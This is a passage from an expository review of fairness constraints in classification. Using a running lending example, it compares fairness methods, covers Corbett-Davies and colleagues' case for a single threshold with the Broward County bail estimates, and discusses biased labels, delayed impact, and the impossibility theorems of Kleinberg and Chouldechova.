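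In the experiments, hypervolume measures each method's whole trade-off curve. It is the area of accuracy and disparity combinations that the method matches or beats, bounded by a reference point with low accuracy and high disparity. A larger hypervolume is better. The figures are means over five runs, with standard deviations for the two methods that share the same threshold search.

| Data | Plug-in rule | GFB | Best of the three other methods |
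|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.726 ± 0.026 | 0.820 ± 0.005 | 0.773 |
| UTKFace | 0.820 ± 0.020 | 0.858 ± 0.025 | 0.888 |
| Adult | 0.785 ± 0.041 | 0.801 ± 0.038 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 ± 0.084 | 0.816 ± 0.038 | 0.841 |

GFB had a higher mean than the plug-in rule on all four data sets, but the differences on Adult and COMPAS were small compared with the variation between runs. The evidence is clearer for the two photograph data sets, where the network has to learn its features from pixels. FairBiNN, which must train a new model for every tolerance, had the best result on UTKFace and COMPAS. It also produced some poor rules at other settings, and GFB did best on all four data sets by a second measure that penalises such rules.

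### Several criteria at once

When Jiang and Dobriban imposed four limits at once, accuracy fell by 7 points on COMPAS and 10 on ACSIncome. Their tests also included earlier methods. They trained small neural networks with 50 random seeds, using 30% of the data for the model, 35% for the correction and 35% for testing.

On COMPAS, the earlier method MFOpt kept 63% accuracy but left a gap of 26 points in acceptance rates, barely below the original 28. META, another earlier method, kept all four average gaps at 6 points or less, but its accuracy was 50%, the same as random guessing. Jiang and Dobriban's method reached 61% accuracy.

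Counting a limit as met whenever the average gap is within two standard deviations of it also makes the test easier for less consistent methods to pass. META passes even though its gaps had standard deviations of 16 to 19 points, so some runs must have violated the limits badly.

Controlling only equalised odds had much the same effect as controlling only demographic parity. It lowered accuracy by about one point on each data set, and the predictive parity gaps were 14 points on COMPAS and 33 on ACSIncome. Most of the accuracy loss therefore comes from adding predictive parity to the other criteria.

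### Estimating the best achievable curve

Comparing trained models shows which one did best, but not how much better a rule could be. Sharma and colleagues' method estimates the optimal curve directly from each person's group and class probabilities (soft labels).

The method splits the list in two. For a given λ, it uses one part to estimate the group sizes and thresholds, then applies the thresholds to the other part and calculates the probability that each decision is a mistake. With the example's thresholds of 0.618 and 0.382, a group 1 applicant with a soft label of 0.6 is refused, which is a mistake with probability 0.6. A group 0 applicant at 0.45 gets a loan, which is a mistake with probability 0.55. The average of these probabilities over all applicants in the second part estimates the error rate, and the share accepted in each group gives the disparity. Repeating this for different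 values of λ traces the curve.

Soft labels make the estimate precise because they remove the randomness of individual outcomes. To estimate the Bayes error of the example population to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence, a lender would need about 800 exact soft labels, or about 7,200 applicants with ordinary labels and the optimal decisions. Sharma and colleagues' general guarantee requires about 860,000 soft labels in the second part alone for the same precision, so it is far too conservative for choosing a sample size.

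The guarantees assume exact soft labels, a λ fixed in advance, and class probabilities with a bounded density in each group. The curve is for group-aware rules, so a blind method, which can't use group membership, may lie well above it even if it does as well as any blind method can.

Sharma and colleagues compared their curve with four methods, including the reductions approach, on all three data sets. Their curve was lower than the others and varied least over five runs, except that for demographic parity a method called MIFPO usually gave a lower curve. They explain that MIFPO optimises its own lower bound, which need not equal the true optimum.

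Several of the rival methods also had error rates well above the estimated Bayes error even without a fairness constraint. Sharma and colleagues suggest overfitting as the cause. Whatever the cause, this part of the gap comes from the model rather than the constraint, so a lender that attributed the whole gap to the constraint would overestimate the constraint's effect on error.

Errors in the soft labels can push the estimated curve too low even if they average out to zero. Suppose an image is a 50–50 case, so that any decision is wrong half the time, and five people label it independently. Their votes will usually split 3–2 or 4–1, which makes the image look easier than it is. On average, the method would estimate an error of 31% for such images instead of 50%. Using more annotators reduces this bias.

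## Whether the constrained optimum is the right target

All of these methods aim at the constrained optimum, but it is a separate question whether a lender should. One way to approach it is to turn the thresholds back into costs. By the earlier cost formula, a threshold θ treats an accepted defaulter as k = θ/(1 − θ) times as bad as a refused repayer. In the example population, the exact constraints imply these values of k:

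| Exact constraint | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Predictive equality | 1.33 | 0.76 |
| Equal opportunity | 1.48 | 0.67 |
| Demographic parity | 1.62 | 0.62 |
| Predictive parity | 0.81 | 1.41 |

The values for demographic parity match the relative error costs in the reweighting example. They also depend on group sizes. They would be 1.09 and 0.45 if group 0 made up a tenth of the population, and 2.63 and 0.90 if it made up nine tenths. It is hard to see why the harm of refusing one reliable applicant should depend on the size of the applicant's group.

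A lender that adopts a parity constraint need not believe any of this, because it may value a small gap for its own sake. In that case, λ is the extra expected loss it will accept per unit reduction in the gap, and the thresholds follow from λ. The dispute is about whether a smaller gap is worth the extra loss.

### The case for a single threshold

In their 2017 paper on bail, Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured the value of a rule by its immediate utility,

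E[d(η − c)],

where d is the probability of detention, η the probability of a violent crime if released, and c the cost of one detention, measured in violent crimes prevented. The best rule detains exactly the people with η above c, whatever their group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, built a general case against parity constraints on this result, and Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) later expanded it under the same title. The argument needs four premises:

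- The value of a rule is the sum of the values of its individual decisions.
- Each kind of error costs the same, whoever it concerns.
- The estimated probabilities are right, and the label records what the decision-maker cares about.
- Decisions do not change people's later behaviour or prospects.

If all four hold, a parity constraint can only lower welfare. Acceptance rates and error rates will still differ between groups, because these rates average over everyone on one side of the threshold, while the best decision depends on the people at the threshold. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. The 2023 version includes a theorem that for almost every set of continuous risk distributions, no utility-maximising rule satisfies demographic parity or predictive equality.

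A fairness constraint that lowers accuracy need not benefit either group. In the example population, demographic parity raises the error rate from 25% in both groups to 26.4% in group 1 and 26.6% in group 0. If classification errors harm the group in which they occur, both groups are worse off.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues give a medical example based on a survey of about 15,000 US adults. Screening everyone with at least a 1.5% risk of diabetes means testing 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. Screening 75% of each group would require a threshold of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for White Americans. Some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would then miss a useful test, some White Americans would take a needless one, and nobody would gain, since there is no shortage of tests.

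This example suits the argument especially well because doctor and patient want the same thing. A loan applicant or defendant usually wants a favourable decision whatever the probability, so a lower threshold for one group does benefit some of its members.

### The estimates from Broward County

The 2017 paper also estimated how much less violent crime would be prevented under parity. It used records that the news organisation ProPublica had compiled on 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. The label was an arrest for a violent crime within two years. Corbett-Davies and colleagues fitted a logistic regression without race as an input. For each criterion, they found the thresholds that prevented the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants. The results are averages over 100 random splits into training and test data.

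| Criterion | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Detainees whom a single threshold would release |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Predictive equality | 7% | 14% |
| Demographic parity among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The single threshold also had a drawback, because it detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those with no later arrest for a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

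These figures are historical estimates for one county, and no court tried using the rules. The paper calls the detainees in the last column low risk, but this only means that they fall below the single threshold, perhaps by very little. The label also records arrests rather than crimes.

Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated thresholds for the same county, assuming that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime. The best single threshold is then 25%, while equal false positive rates require 17% for one group and 31% for the other. In the preprint, they assign 17% to black defendants, but this must be a slip, because they then say that white defendants face the overly strict threshold. With the figures swapped, society would detain about six white defendants to prevent one violent crime, but only about three black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that if most victims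 of violence live in the offender's own community, the lenient threshold harms black communities.

### Costs that differ between people

Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that assuming equal costs is a simplification. For example, detaining the only carer of young children does more harm than detaining someone without children. They also allow that the social cost of detention might, hypothetically, be higher for one racial group than for another, which could justify separate thresholds.

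Demographic parity would be optimal on these grounds in the example population only if the relative cost of a wrongful refusal were 2.6 times as high in group 0 as in group 1. That is conceivable if members of group 0 have less savings and fewer other lenders to turn to. But a lender that knew these costs could set its thresholds from them directly, and those thresholds would produce parity only by coincidence.

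The premise that a rule's value is a sum over individuals can also fail. Universities may care about the makeup of the whole class, and loans to a historically poor community may benefit people who never applied. Critics of parity reply that constraining the gap is still the wrong way to pursue these goals. Suppose society wants few errors and more loans for group 0. Demographic parity accepts 38.2% of group 0, with an overall error rate of 26.5%. If the lender accepts the same members of group 0 but leaves group 1's threshold at 1/2, the error rate falls to 25.8% and group 1 gets more loans too. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues prove similar results for college admissions. They find that several popular fairness criteria almost always lead to a less diverse and less academically prepared class than a college could otherwise admit.

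The strongest reply in favor of parity is that a regulator can count acceptances by group but cannot observe the harm of each refusal, and a lender that chooses its own costs can choose ones that suit it. The gap in acceptance rates may also matter in itself. For example, if borrowers compete for the same houses, extra loans to group 1 make group 0's loans worth less.

### When the labels are biased

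If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they record more arrests there for the same behaviour. Random label errors that affect both groups equally can leave the best rule unchanged, but errors that hide positives in one group change it. In that case, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data*, a fairness constraint can make a classifier more accurate.

Suppose group 0 makes up a quarter of applicants. In both groups, half the applicants have a class probability of 0.8 and half have 0.2, so the best rule accepts the better half of each group. But the loan officers who labelled the training data recorded 60% of the positives in group 0 as negatives. The better half of group 0 therefore appears to have a class probability of 0.32, so a lender that minimises recorded errors refuses the whole group.

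Under equal opportunity, a lender that refused all of group 0 would also have to refuse all of group 1, which would add more recorded errors than it removed. The officers mislabelled positives at the same rate in both halves of group 0, so accepting the better half still captures 80% of the recorded positives, the same as in group 1. The rule with the fewest recorded errors under the constraint is therefore the truly best rule.

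For the general condition, let r be group 0's share of the population and e the probability that a true label differs from the best rule's prediction. Let ν be the share of group 0's positives with the wrong label, and let β₁ and β₀ be the shares of its positives and negatives that reach the training data at all. Recovery requires

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)(1 − 2ν)β₁ − eβ₀] > 0,

together with a similar inequality that rules out accepting everybody. In the example, both hold as long as group 0 makes up less than 62.5% of applicants. Beyond that point, the constrained lender does best on the recorded data by refusing everyone in both groups.

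Other remedies depend more on the kind of bias:

- Equalised odds works if positives are merely missing from the data, under the same condition. It fails with wrong labels, because mislabelled applicants count as false positives. In the example, the correct rule has a recorded false positive rate of 42.5% in group 0 and 20% in group 1.
- Demographic parity fails if positives are missing, because the correct rule then accepts a smaller share of group 0 in the data than of group 1. Blum and Stangl write that it also fails with wrong labels alone. That seems to be a mistake, since relabelling people does not change any rule's acceptance rates.
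- Reweighting group 0's positives until the base rates match can correct either problem alone. It can fail when some of group 0's negatives are missing and some of its positives are mislabelled, because the two biases can cancel in the base rate while many labels remain wrong.

The theorem also assumes that the groups have equal true base rates and that the best rule's errors are spread uniformly, so that class probabilities take only two values. If they vary continuously, recovery may be partial. Suppose two equally large groups both have uniformly distributed class probabilities, and half of group 0's positives are mislabeled. Without a constraint, the lender refuses everyone in group 0, and the true error rate across both groups is 37.5%. Under equal opportunity, it accepts people in both groups whose true class probabilities are above 2/3, which lowers the error rate to 27.8%, compared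 with the best possible rate of 25%. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends exact recovery to any distribution and any family of classifiers, provided that the most accurate classifier in the family is already fair and satisfies a robustness condition.

A real lender cannot detect the bias from the data alone. If the better half of group 0 really had a class probability of 0.32, the records would look the same, and equal opportunity would make the lender accept people who mostly default. Critics of parity therefore recommend better labels. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prefer arrests for violent crimes to arrests for minor ones as labels, and cite evidence that the racial distribution of violent arrests matches victims' reports. A lender with no better label has to decide from outside knowledge whether equal base rates are more plausible than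 the recorded ones.

### Effects on later outcomes

A default can damage the borrower's credit for years, so a more generous threshold can harm the people it is supposed to help. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) study this in a model with one round of lending in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after a default, and the outcome for a group is its average change in score. They assume that any loan with a positive expected profit also raises the borrower's expected score. Under this assumption, a bank that maximises profit never lowers a group's average score, but imposing demographic parity or equal opportunity can raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged.

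Suppose repayment adds 70 points in the example population and a default removes 50, so a loan helps the borrower on average if the repayment probability is above 5/12, or about 0.417. With a threshold of 1/2 for everybody, group 0 gains 7.5 points per member. Demographic parity raises the gain to 7.9 points if the groups are equally large. If group 0 makes up a tenth of the population, parity lowers its threshold to 0.308, and the gain falls to 7.0 points because many of the additional borrowers default.

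Liu and colleagues find no general ranking of the two criteria. Equal opportunity is often more cautious, but if the disadvantaged group already has the higher true positive rate, it can make the bank lend less to that group than it would without a constraint. Measurement error strengthens the case for constraints, because a bank that underestimates a group's scores lends it too little, so a constraint that increases lending is more likely to help.

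They also propose maximising the group's expected gain directly, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, if the limit allows, the threshold for group 0 is 0.417, regardless of the group's size or what happens in group 1. This supports the critics' view that decision-makers should model consequences instead of equalising rates. But the method needs a reliable model of how loans affect borrowers, and the basic version assumes that a refusal has no effect on the applicant's score. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) offers a classification algorithm that keeps the probability of an unfair long-term result below a level the user chooses.

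### Calibration and equal error rates

Two well-known theorems limit what any rule can achieve when base rates differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider scores. They ask for calibration within each group, equal average scores among the positives of both groups, and equal average scores among the negatives. Let π be a group's base rate, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average scores of its positives and negatives. Calibration makes the group's average score equal its base rate, so

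π = πm₁ + (1 − π)m₀, or π(1 − m₁) = (1 − π)m₀.

If m₁ and m₀ are the same in both groups, this equation gives both groups the same π, except when prediction is perfect (m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0). In the example population, the true class probabilities are calibrated, but repayers have an average score of 2/3 in group 1 and 1/2 in group 0.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a similar result for decisions. If T is the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the odds that a positive prediction is correct are

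[π/(1 − π)] × (T/F).

A classifier with equal T and F across groups with different base rates therefore violates predictive parity, unless its predictions are perfect. In the example, under the best rule with exact equalised odds, 76% of accepted applicants repay in group 1 and 61% in group 0. The dispute over COMPAS, the risk score used in Broward County, involved the same conflict. ProPublica objected to the score's unequal error rates, and the score's developers replied that its positive predictions were equally accurate for black and white defendants.

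Neither theorem settles how many thresholds to use. A lender can keep a calibrated score and still equalise the error rates of its decisions by treating the same score differently in each group. A single threshold can also conflict with parity when base rates are equal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulate two populations with the same average risk, but one has more people at high risk and therefore higher detention and false positive rates.

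Calibration does not guarantee that a single threshold is fair, either. In another of their examples, 20% of both black and white defendants would reoffend. A court gives black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40% but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated, yet with a common threshold of 30%, the court detains only black defendants. The argument for one threshold therefore holds only if the probabilities are the best available, not just calibrated.

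Corbett-Davies and Goel interpret the theorems as conflicts between flawed criteria, not as a basic limit on fairness. Supporters of a particular criterion can reply that the theorems only mean that one must choose among the criteria, and that the choice should depend on who bears the cost of each error.

### When behaviour responds to the rule

Both theorems treat base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let people choose whether to comply, for example with tax rules, knowing how an algorithm will classify them. Complying raises a person's chance of a favourable decision from F to T. If that decision is worth s to the person, they comply when the cost of doing so is at most

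s(T − F).

A single threshold can therefore give the groups different incentives. If applicants in the example could choose to become repayers, that choice would raise their chance of a loan by 50 percentage points in group 1 but by only 37.5 in group 0. Under demographic parity, the figures are 47 and 44. Penn and Patty also describe a 2020 result by Jung and colleagues that the rule that maximises compliance has equal error rates if the evidence about behaviour is equally informative in both groups. Equal error rates then follow from a welfare goal and do not conflict with it. The rule applies the same standard of evidence to everyone, so the groups have different thresholds on the class probability when their base rates differ.

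Penn and Patty prove that a designer can always achieve equal error rates and predictive parity together by first equalising T and F and then adjusting s in each group until the base rates match. The price may be unequal stakes, meaning that the same decision is worth more to one group than to the other. Their examples use normally distributed compliance costs:

| Mean and standard deviation of costs, groups X and Y | Stakes that equalise the base rates | Compliance in both groups |
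|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1; 1 and 1 | higher for Y | 50% |
| 0 and 2; 1 and 1 | equal | 84% |
| 0 and 2; −1 and 1 | equal, but negative | 16% |

In the first case, complying is systematically costlier for group Y, so equal stakes cannot produce equal base rates. In the last case, they can, but only if the designer punishes compliance, which few people would call fair. The middle case satisfies every criterion, and still does when the costs change slightly.

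The model suits ongoing choices such as tax compliance, but not facts that nobody can change, such as a criminal record or a medical condition. It also assumes that people know the error rates they face. For a lender, setting unequal stakes could mean offering one group cheaper loans, which would raise the same objection as separate thresholds.
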